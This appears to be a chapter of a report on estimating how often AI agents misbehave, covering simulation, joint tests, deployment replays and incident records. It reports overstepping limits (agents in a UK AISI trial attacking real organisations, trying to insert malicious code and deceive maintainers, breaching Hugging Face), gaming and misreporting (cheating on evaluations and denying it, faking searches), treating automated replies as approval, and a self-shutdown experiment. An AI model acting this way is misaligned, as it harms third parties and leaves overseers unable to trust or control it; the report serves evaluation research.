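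Let d be the chance that Bobble sends an AI that steals. In thousands of dollars, Alice earns an average of 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts without simulating and 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates. The two amounts are equal when d is 7 per cent. Let t be the chance that Alice trusts without simulating. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating and an average of 150t by stealing, and these amounts are equal when t is one sixth. Alice therefore simulates five times in six. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

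Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because there is still an equilibrium in which Alice walks out, since Bobble would probably steal. Lowering the price of simulation doesn't make Alice simulate more often. At $1,000 she would still simulate five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between stealing and cooperating, but Bobble would steal only 1 per cent of the time. If simulation costs more than $20,000, Alice does better to walk out, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation and simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both players do better than they could without simulation.

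Alice would gain more if she could commit to simulating, perhaps by paying the programmer in advance. Bobble would then always cooperate, and she would earn $18,000. *Open Problems*, a list of research questions about the limits of evaluation, notes that this commitment need only outweigh the cost of simulating, which is $7,000 here. Without simulation, Bobble would have to commit to cooperating strongly enough to outweigh the extra $125,000 it could gain by stealing. *Open Problems* works this out for the trust game but leaves the extension to games in general unsolved.

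In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so trust cannot make both players better off. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first $1, and otherwise the first pays the second $1. When both choose at random, the first player loses 80 cents a round on average. If the first player can simulate the second for free, it can match every time and win $1 a round. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can never benefit the simulated player in a zero-sum game, so that player has no reason to share its code.

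Simulation can even harm both players if their cooperation depends on a secret. In another of the paper's examples, two partners could earn 100 each from a business, and the profits would go into an account that one of them protects with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first would refuse the partnership, and neither would earn the 100.

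A tester like the insurer can treat the failure rate as a fixed quantity to estimate, at least while the agents and their conditions stay the same. If the pipeline mishandles 1 per cent of claims, running 3,000 tests instead of 300 measures that rate more precisely but does not change it. Alice, however, is a player, and Bobble's 7 per cent rate depends on how often she simulates. If she assumed the rate was a fixed property of Bobble's AI and stopped simulating, Bobble would do best to steal every time. The insurer could be in Alice's position if it bought its fraud agent from a supplier that knew which tests the agent had to pass.

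Kovařík and colleagues also assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do, including the outcome of any random choice. But a language-model agent can act differently in two identical runs. If Bobble's AI stole at random in 7 per cent of runs, a single simulation would show no theft 93 per cent of the time, and Alice would need about 42 simulations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. She would also have to trust that Bobble had given her the code it would really use. The insurer can check that the code is the same, because it installs the agents it tested.

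## Tests with counterparties of unknown design

A company whose purchasing agent deals with suppliers' agents cannot install those agents in its own sandbox, so it has to simulate them with plausible stand-ins or test jointly with the suppliers. Reid and colleagues consider joint tests more valid, but a company can run simulations alone and as often as it likes.

### Games with unfamiliar partners

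Before language-model agents existed, researchers who trained AI systems to play games found that the scores of systems trained together are a poor guide to how they will do with systems they did not train with. Systems that learn together can come to rely on each other's habits. For example, two that always keep left in a narrow corridor will pass each other smoothly, but either will collide with a newcomer that keeps right.

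DeepMind's Melting Pot tests agents with players they did not meet in training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 "substrates", which are game worlds with their own rules, and more than 250 test scenarios. Each scenario combines a substrate with a "background population" of ready-made players. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but not with the background population. If an agent does well in training but badly in the test, the unfamiliar players are the likely cause, because the substrate is the same.

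In "resident" scenarios, the agents under test outnumber the background players, so the test shows whether their way of cooperating survives a few newcomers. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and must learn the majority's customs. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest recording the background players' average reward, because agents can do well at others' expense. For example, a purchasing agent that got low prices by deceiving suppliers would earn a high reward while the suppliers' average reward fell.

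### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to language-model agents. It reports on a contest held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. In Concordia, a text simulation, each agent writes what it wants to do in ordinary language, and a program called the game master decides what happens. The contest used five substrates.

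| Substrate | What the players do | What makes cooperation hard |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub for the evening. | Each has a favourite, and a pub may be closed. |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit. | Pressing for more profit can lose the deal. |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike. | A strike raises everyone's pay if enough join, but those who keep working still earn wages. |
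| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games. | A contestant can break a promise. |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. | The elders also have to satisfy their own villagers. |

Entrants wrote only the scaffold, and every entry ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, so a team could not win by paying for a better model. The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Entrants could try their agents on public scenarios for two months. The organisers then ran the final entries in 14 new scenarios, with background players that no entrant had seen. These players followed recognisable human strategies, such as naive altruism, stubbornness, or cooperating only with those who cooperate. A few populations were uncooperative, to test whether an agent could avoid being exploited.

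Smith and colleagues define the score for a scenario as the share of its players who follow jointly cooperative strategies. If three of four workers joined a strike that needed them, the score would be 0.75. However, they ranked the entrants by average returns, the points each agent earned for itself. They justify this by the design of the scenarios, in which an agent should do well only if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain.

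That design limits what the contest can show about propensity. An agent that always deals fairly would earn about as much as one that deals fairly only when it is profitable, because fair dealing is profitable in nearly every scenario. The contest mainly tests whether agents can cooperate with strangers. Testing whether they are inclined to would also require scenarios in which cheating a stranger is profitable and safe.

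The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in a scenario, to 1, the best. The average approached 0.9 in one scenario and was below 0.5 in most. The expected score fell by 0.1 to 0.2 for each of these skills that a scenario called for: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent".

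Before the contest began, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it required. Statistical models used these labels, the substrate and the agent's role to predict scores on scenarios left out of the fitting. For most agents, these predictions were more accurate than the agent's own average, but for some they were less accurate. This modestly supports the idea that evaluators can predict how an agent will do in a new social situation from a description of it.

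The five leading entries and the baseline then played one another, and the order changed. The organisers ranked agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess. The first-round leader fell from 1,588 points to 1,433 and came last of the six, while the entry that had been fourth won. On the usual Elo scale, the former leader's estimated chance of beating the eventual winner fell from 53 per cent under the first-round ratings to 32 per cent under the final ones. Three other ranking methods placed the former leader fourth of six, so it may not have been the weakest, but all four put the same entry first. A company that had chosen its agent from the first-round results would have bought one that did poorly against other good agents.

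Several participants also told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the new ones. Smith and colleagues think the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. They add that the model sometimes produced meaningless output, so some failures may have been unrelated to cooperation. Today's models are far stronger than Gemma 2, so the average of 0.426 is out of date. The change in ranking is more relevant to current evaluators, because it happened with the same model against different opponents.

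### What an agent believes about its counterparty

Reid and colleagues suggest that a company without access to real counterparties could test its agent against other instances of the same agent. This is cheap, but it will mislead the company if the agent treats a copy differently from a stranger. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026), Perrault and Wilder examined this possibility in an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight model GLM 5.3.

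In Perrault and Wilder's test, the prompt describes the model as one of many instances on a platform, where it earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for its computing. If its balance falls below zero, the platform shuts it down permanently. The model then chooses between two packages of work, each of which pays both it and another model. The other model takes no part in the choice and is only described in the prompt, in a sentence or two. Perrault and Wilder used seven such descriptions. In two of them, the other model has the same weights (the numbers set in training) and has been given the same text, and the prompt calls it either the model's "continuation" or a "fork". The others include an instance with the same weights and a different history, a model with different weights, one with different weights but similar goals, and an unknown model that mostly spends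 its spare resources on video games.

There were four kinds of choice:

1. **Credits.** The model can take some credits or let the other have 40. If it is indifferent between 20 for itself and 40 for the other, its exchange rate is 0.5. A rate of 1 means that it values both equally.
2. **Its own shutdown.** The model has 9 credits. It can take 1 more and survive, or give the other model 10,000 and be shut down.
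3. **The other's shutdown.** The model can take 100 credits, or give the other the 1 credit that would save it.
4. **Tasks.** The model can give up some of the work it prefers so that the other gets more of the work that it would prefer itself. The pay is the same either way.

GPT-5.6 Sol had an exchange rate of 1 with its continuation, its fork and the model with similar goals, and a lower rate with the other counterparties. It often accepted its own shutdown to enrich its "continuation" but almost never to enrich its "fork", although the two prompts differed only in that word. It gave up preferred tasks for its continuation about half the time and less often for any other counterparty. GLM 5.3's behavior was broadly similar. Claude Fable 5.1 had an exchange rate of 1 with nearly every counterparty, accepted its own shutdown and refused to let others be shut down. The main exception was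 the model that played video games, which it was more willing to allow to be shut down.

Perrault and Wilder then changed the circumstances and kept the descriptions as they were.

| Change | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future counterparties can see the model's choices | Gives others more credits and preferred tasks, but is no readier to accept its own shutdown or prevent another's | Gives more credits and preferred tasks to models unlike itself | Changes little |
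| The prompt describes a training evaluation that rewards the model's own credits | Cooperates much less | Cooperates less with every counterparty | Values its copies' credits above those of other models |

A company that tests GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM 5.3 with simulated counterparties and no public record of past dealings may underestimate how generous the agent would be in a marketplace that keeps one. The company also has to decide what the agent will believe about the simulated suppliers, since one word in a supplier's description can change the agent's choice. In deployment, suppliers' agents will write some of those descriptions, and one could claim to share the purchasing agent's goals. The company could include that claim in its tests.

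The experiment does not predict how any of these models would behave in a real negotiation. Perrault and Wilder say that current models have no firm dispositions in this area and that changing the framing can alter their behaviour dramatically. They offer the work mainly as a method for studying later models. Some estimates also rest on small samples. In one condition Claude Fable 5.1 refused 43 of 48 requests, so its rate there comes from five answers.

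They also counted how often the models mentioned that the situation might be a test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses. Even when the prompt announced an evaluation, GLM 5.3 mentioned it in only 46 per cent of responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in only 29 per cent. Because models often don't mention a test they have been told about, a model's silence is weak evidence that it believes the situation is real.

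### Simulated customers compared with people

To measure the error in a simulation, researchers have to run the same agent against both simulated and real counterparties. Two studies from 2026 did this for customer service, where tests usually replace the human customer with a language model. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes flights or handles shop orders for a customer while following company policy.

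Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. They measured four kinds of behaviour: style of communication, how much information the customer gives at once, requests for clarification, and reactions to the agent's mistakes. For each feature of behaviour, the similarity between a simulator's value M and the human value H is

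similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

If people express uncertainty in 30 per cent of their messages and a simulator does so in 10 per cent, the similarity is 50. Other measures compare simulated and human customers on the ratings they gave the agent afterwards and on the agent's success rate with them. The success measure uses the average gap between the two success rates across five groups of tasks, sorted by difficulty. An overall index from 0 to 100 combines all six measures.

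| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to mistakes | Ratings | Gap in success rate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 points | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 points | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 points | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 points | 71.2 |

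DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest overall among the simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have complained. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. An agent that breaks policy only when a customer gets angry would probably pass such a test.

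The overall index is a poor guide to choosing a simulator. GPT-4o resembled people less than GPT-5.1 did, but its gap in success rates was little more than half as large and only 1.5 points above the gap between different groups of people. Part of that human gap is presumably chance, because each group tried each task once. If the company wants to know how often its agent succeeds or breaks a rule, it should choose the simulator that best reproduces that rate, even if the simulator's messages sound less human.

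Using a stronger model does not reliably help. Training a model specifically to imitate users did not reliably help either, at least among the four small models of this kind, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 overall. The human participants are also an imperfect comparison, because they were paid to play a part and had no flights of their own at stake.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated the agent's success rate on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

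No single correction would fix the error, because its direction changes with task difficulty. Lowering every simulated success rate by 5 points would improve the estimates for moderate tasks and worsen them for hard ones. Multiplying every simulated failure rate by a fixed safety factor would have the same limitation.

Both studies measured whether agents completed tasks for people, so their figures do not apply to rule-breaking among agents. A simulated supplier's agent may be more realistic than a simulated human customer in one respect, because both it and the real agent are language models. The company would still have to guess the real agent's instructions, its tools and the strength of its model.

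### Varying the simulated strangers

A simulated population reflects the assumptions of the people who built it. If they assume that suppliers' agents are polite and no cleverer than their own, the purchasing agent will face only opponents like that. Evaluators usually respond by building several populations on different assumptions and reporting how much the results differ.

The strength of the other side is an obvious thing to vary. Reid and colleagues list unequal information and capability among the conditions that make failures more likely, and warn that the inequality can compound over repeated dealings. A company might run its purchasing agent against four invented populations and get these rates of overspending:

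| Simulated suppliers' agents | Orders above the limit |
|---|---|
| Copies of the company's own agent | 0.2% |
| Agents on a weaker model | 0.3% |
| Agents on a stronger model | 1.1% |
| Agents on a stronger model, told to press for a bigger sale | 2.6% |

The average is 1.05 per cent, but it depends on how many populations of each kind the company happened to build. Adding a second population of weak agents with a rate of 0.3 per cent would lower the average to 0.9 per cent, even if the agent and its real suppliers stayed the same. The range, from 0.2 to 2.6 per cent, is more informative because the company can see from it that overspending depends heavily on the supplier, and which kind of supplier to worry about.

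The company cannot tell from its simulations how likely a real population is to be worse than all four simulated ones, because it chose those four itself. If they had been drawn at random from the same pool as the real one, each of the five would be equally likely to be the worst, so the chance would be one in five. Lowering it to one in 20 would take 19 simulated populations. With chosen populations, the chance may be lower if the company deliberately built harsher suppliers than it will meet, or much higher if real suppliers use a tactic it never imagined.

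### Testing the real agents together

In a joint test, each organisation brings its own agent, so testers don't have to guess how the counterparties are designed. According to Reid and colleagues, such a test would need shared rules that oblige every member to take part. It would also need a sandbox that approximates deployment, runs for long periods, records what the agents do and gives all members access to the results. Members would need a way to register and enter their agents, which is difficult when the agents come from different vendors, whose standards for matters such as proving identity may not be compatible.

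Some failures can appear only when an agent is tested with counterparties of unknown design. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, competing sellers on a marketplace use agents to set prices. Each agent detects that its rivals match any cut and often follow a rise. After many changes, prices settle well above the competitive level, although no agent has sent another a message about pricing. A seller that tested its agent against fixed prices would never see this. Reid and colleagues argue that such failures, along with deceptive bargaining, arise only when the parties' goals really diverge.

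Divergent goals are hard to reproduce in a sandbox where the money is imaginary. Members may also hold back, since a supplier that enters its real agent shows its customers the lowest price the agent will accept. If the supplier uses invented prices instead, the test becomes less like deployment.

One way to create real incentives is to offer prizes, as ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, plans to do. Its *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million to develop ways for AI agents to coordinate, negotiate and verify things with one another securely. The programme's central project is the Arena, a testing ground where some teams will compete to run successful organisations and others will attack them and earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. In its *Request for Proposal* (2026), which sought a partner to build the Arena, ARIA promised a prize fund of several million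 pounds and entry for anyone in the world. ARIA first planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to open it in early 2027. It has published an initial specification for comment, but there are no results yet.

The Arena should produce good evidence about what determined attackers can make agents do. It will be less useful for estimating how often agents misbehave in ordinary trade, because the prizes will determine who enters and how they behave. Teams may also build agents specially for the contest, as the Concordia entrants did.

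A supplier in a marketplace might do something similar on purpose, by entering a cautious version of its agent in the joint test and deploying a pushier one. Reid and colleagues describe attestations, which are claims about an agent's model version, permissions or safeguards that others can verify without trusting whoever issued them. If the marketplace required the same attestation in the test and in live trading, a supplier could not easily swap in a different version. Attestations would not help if the agent recognised the sandbox and behaved better there.

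Results also expire when a member changes its agent. If 12 members each update their agent every eight weeks, one of the agents changes every four or five days on average. The members need not repeat every test, because an update to one agent affects only 11 of the 66 pairs, and a permanent sandbox could rerun those 11 automatically. But collusion among sellers can involve many agents at once, and an update to one could affect the whole group.

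Joint tests are also slow if negotiations last for days, so they will rarely provide enough trials to measure a low rate precisely. Simulations can provide the trials, and a joint test can show how wrong the simulations are. Suppose the purchasing agent overspends in 120 of 30,000 simulated negotiations, or 0.4 per cent. In a joint test with real suppliers' agents and the same kinds of order, it overspends in 9 of 600, or 1.5 per cent. The simulation therefore underestimates the rate by a factor of nearly four. With only nine cases, the true factor could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 7, but using this range is better than guessing a safety factor. The company could then adjust its simulated suppliers until they reproduced the joint result, and check them against the next joint test.

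The correction holds for the suppliers that took part, as long as their agents stay much the same. In an open environment, where nobody can require counterparties to join a test, a company can compare its simulations with real counterparties only by examining its agent's past dealings.

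## Records of deployed agents and how they go out of date

A company can replay real past conversations with a new model to forecast how often the model will misbehave. It can also let agents act on the live internet and count what they do, or study reports of incidents, its own and other people's. Replays and live trials both produce a rate, while an incident report shows only that something can happen. All of these records describe past conditions, so they become less useful as conditions change.

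### Forecasts from production traffic

OpenAI has tested the replay method on ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
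4. Grade the replies for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

They applied the method to the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving the user about a tool. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

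| Kind of content | Real rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The replays usually predicted correctly whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the right direction in 12 of them, while one of OpenAI's usual tests, which reuses prompts that provoked misbehaviour in the past, did so in seven.

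Predicting the size of a rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their replay-based forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The forecasts beat this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but were no better on average. Eleven kinds had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the forecasts did better for eight of them. They did better for only three of the other nine. A company can't use this difference to decide when to trust a forecast, because it learns only after release which rates changed.

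The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one. If the set-up had matched perfectly, changes in users' conversations from one model to the next would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because developers can fix problems in their own set-ups.

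Replays also largely avoid the problem of models recognising tests. A detector classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and at least 98.9 per cent of runs in conventional evaluations.

The method suits a chatbot better than an agent that negotiates, because it replaces a single reply and the user never reacts to the new one. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns, but their users were people making requests of ChatGPT. A supplier's agent may change its next offer because of one sentence from the purchasing agent. The company's logs contain only the offers suppliers made to the old model, so the company would again have to simulate the supplier after the first new reply.

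Tools cause a similar difficulty. If an unreleased model could act on live systems during a replay, it might do the damage that the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses when they replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To test how realistic the imitation was, they asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real run from a pair. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated run in 11.6 per cent of pairs when the imitating model had no extra help. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, when that model had the original run, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI could supply all of this because it owned the systems. A company could do the same for its internal agents, but it cannot copy a supplier's stock database.

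Even a realistic replay will usually miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

### A rate from a live trial

In July 2026, a UK AISI test of hacking ability unintentionally became a trial of what agents do on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. The testers allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and the investigation found no resulting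 harm.

The models misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent and all had the same chance of misbehaviour, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. But the models clearly differed. AISI reports 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs with misbehaviour must have been Mythos 5's.

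| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% range if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The pooled figure describes none of these models. It depends on how many times the institute happened to run each one.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have resulted from an earlier one, which would make the true range for that model wider than the one in the table.

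The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. OpenAI, describing GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the trial, adds that the agents had no explicit rules for using the internet. But AISI says the mistaken instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that their actions were real, and says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

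### Incidents without a denominator

In the same month, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had breached it. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists this breach with two others. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its evaluations, and Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

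A single confirmed breach refutes a claim that agents never commit one. It doesn't show how often breaches happen, because nobody outside the companies knows how many comparable runs ended without one. Three breaches in 300 runs would be a rate of 1 per cent, while three in 3 million would be one in a million.

The number of reports also depends on who is looking:

expected reports = runs × rate of misbehaviour × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

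If 0.1 per cent of 10,000 runs produced a case, and each case had a 40 per cent chance of being detected and then a 50 per cent chance of being disclosed, the public would hear of two cases out of ten. If detection improved to 80 per cent, it would hear of four, although the agents had not changed. Detection is far from certain in practice. Nobody at UK AISI had set up monitoring to watch its runs as they happened, so it learned of its own incident when general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

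Asking the agents would not fill the gap. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model UK AISI tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 per cent of its runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it.

Incident reports are more useful for deciding what to test. Once evaluators know that a behaviour is possible, they can recreate the circumstances in a sandbox and count how often it happens. Both UK AISI and OpenAI did this after the summer's incidents, and their results show how quickly the rate can change with a new model.

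### A new model

UK AISI tested three OpenAI models in simulations with the cyber classifiers switched off. It counted the runs in which a model completed a supply-chain attack (one on software that other people's systems depend on) without being asked. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.5 never did this, GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did it in 29.2 per cent. If a company had measured the rate with Sol and then switched to Astra without retesting, its recorded rate would have been less than a quarter of Astra's.

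OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: completes an unrequested supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: goes beyond the authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehaviour in simulated internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

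The second row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes an evaluation informed by the Hugging Face incident. The third comes from OpenAI's safety report on the model and covers more than 54,000 tasks.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in ability, because UK AISI's percentages count completed attacks rather than attempts. If both models attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in 16 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 73 per cent, the results would nearly match the table. Ability is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because UK AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models.

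Another possibility is that OpenAI improved Astra's behaviour in the situations it knew about. A developer that has seen one kind of breach can train its next model to avoid it, but the model may learn this without becoming more restrained in general. UK AISI's simulations may also have been misleading, since the institute names the models' awareness of being in a simulation as the main limitation of its results.

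Whichever explanation is right, a company has to run the new model on its own tasks, because it cannot correct its old records by multiplying them by some factor. For Sol and Astra, that factor could be more than four, about one half or zero, depending on which test the company's work most resembles.

Safety judgements can also go out of date when a new model arrives. UK AISI had allowed internet access in its cyber tests because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that after GPT-6.2 Astra, a still newer model, beat the institute's hardest hacking test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

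### New tools

An agent's tools can change while its model stays the same. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets any compatible agent use a calendar, a web browser or a payment service. Developers package these tools in programs called MCP servers. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* tracks public MCP servers from November 2024 to February 2026.

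| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 5,000 | About 177,000 |
| Share of downloads that let an agent act, rather than only read or analyse | 24% | 65% |
| Share of downloads for general-purpose tools in unconstrained settings such as the open web | 41% | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 46 | More than 1,200 |
| Share of new servers with signs of AI assistance | 6% | 55% |

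The figures for payments and AI assistance compare January 2025 with January 2026.

The growth in payment tools matters most for the purchasing agent. Suppose it compared prices last year and recommended purchases to an employee, who placed the orders. The year's logs would contain no overspending, because the agent could not pay. Once the company connects a payment tool, those logs are evidence only about the agent's recommendations.

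The rise in AI assistance affects how fast such changes can come. UK AISI infers from this rise that the supply of human developers no longer limits the creation of tools. The researchers detected AI assistance on 55 per cent of new servers, but the true share could be higher. Some of the increase could also reflect developers leaving clearer traces of the AI systems they use.

Counts of tools also depend heavily on where researchers look. In May 2026 the AI company Cohere (2026) collected 696,291 tools from seven directories, nearly four times the UK total from three months earlier. Much of the difference probably comes from Cohere's wider search rather than from growth in the number of tools.

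These figures count what developers publish and what people download, not propensity, and 90 per cent of the downloads are for software development and other IT work. They are good evidence that the conditions agents operate in are changing quickly, but researchers still have to measure how behaviour changes with those conditions. Forecasts from old traffic can't replace that measurement. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a step change in what a model's tools allow it to do.

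### New counterparties

Reid and colleagues expect organisations' agents to deal with one another more often as partners, customers and suppliers deploy their own. They base this forecast on market trends and do not report how many dealings already involve agents on both sides.

UK AISI's simulations include a small example of how software in a human's place can weaken a safeguard. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused, but the test had no human for comparison, so it doesn't show how much difference one would have made. Still, a company whose agent asks before exceeding a limit should check whether a person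 or software answers.

Some methods of finding misbehaviour in records also assume that the model is talking to a human. OpenAI has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, then consider whether the model did something misaligned to cause it. This can uncover problems that nobody had thought to track. It would probably work less well on negotiations between agents, since a supplier's agent can stay polite even when it loses money in a deal.

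### An environment shaped by agents

Agents may also change the environment in which later agents work, as the theory of performative prediction would suggest. Some evidence suggests that they are altering shared resources. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examines 5,682 GitHub repositories of widely used software and finds that the share of source code changes with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48 per cent in August 2025 to 5.32 per cent in July 2026.

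These figures include only changes whose contributors disclosed using AI, and they vary with the method. For the first half of 2026, the analyst firm RedMonk counted two kinds of disclosure in 15 large projects and arrived at less than 1 per cent. The wider survey, which covered four kinds of disclosure in thousands of projects, gave 4.13 per cent for the same period.

More AI-written code does not by itself mean that agents behave differently. To show a change in behavior, researchers would have to compare the same agent in environments with and without other agents' work. The closest evidence is the live trial, in which agents used accounts and instructions left by an earlier agent. That was one case over four days, and there is still little evidence at scale.

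### What a fixed baseline misses

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, 2026) distinguishes two faults in how evaluators test language models. The test inputs may differ from those the model receives in use, and the tests may run at only a few points in time. The fixed internal baseline that Reid and colleagues recommend addresses the second fault but not the first, so the booking agent's baseline would have stayed the same while its real counterparties changed.

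Suppose the purchasing company saved a set of negotiations in March. By September its suppliers have installed pushier agents, and the company has also updated its own. It could run both versions of its agent on both sets of negotiations and get these rates of overspending:

| Version of the agent | March negotiations | September negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| September | 0.3% | 0.9% |

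If the company had never updated its agent, only the top row would apply, and the fixed baseline would have returned 0.4 per cent every month while the real rate tripled. With the update, the baseline shows an improvement from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent, but the real rate has more than doubled, from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. The update made the agent better in both months, but not by enough to offset the change in suppliers.

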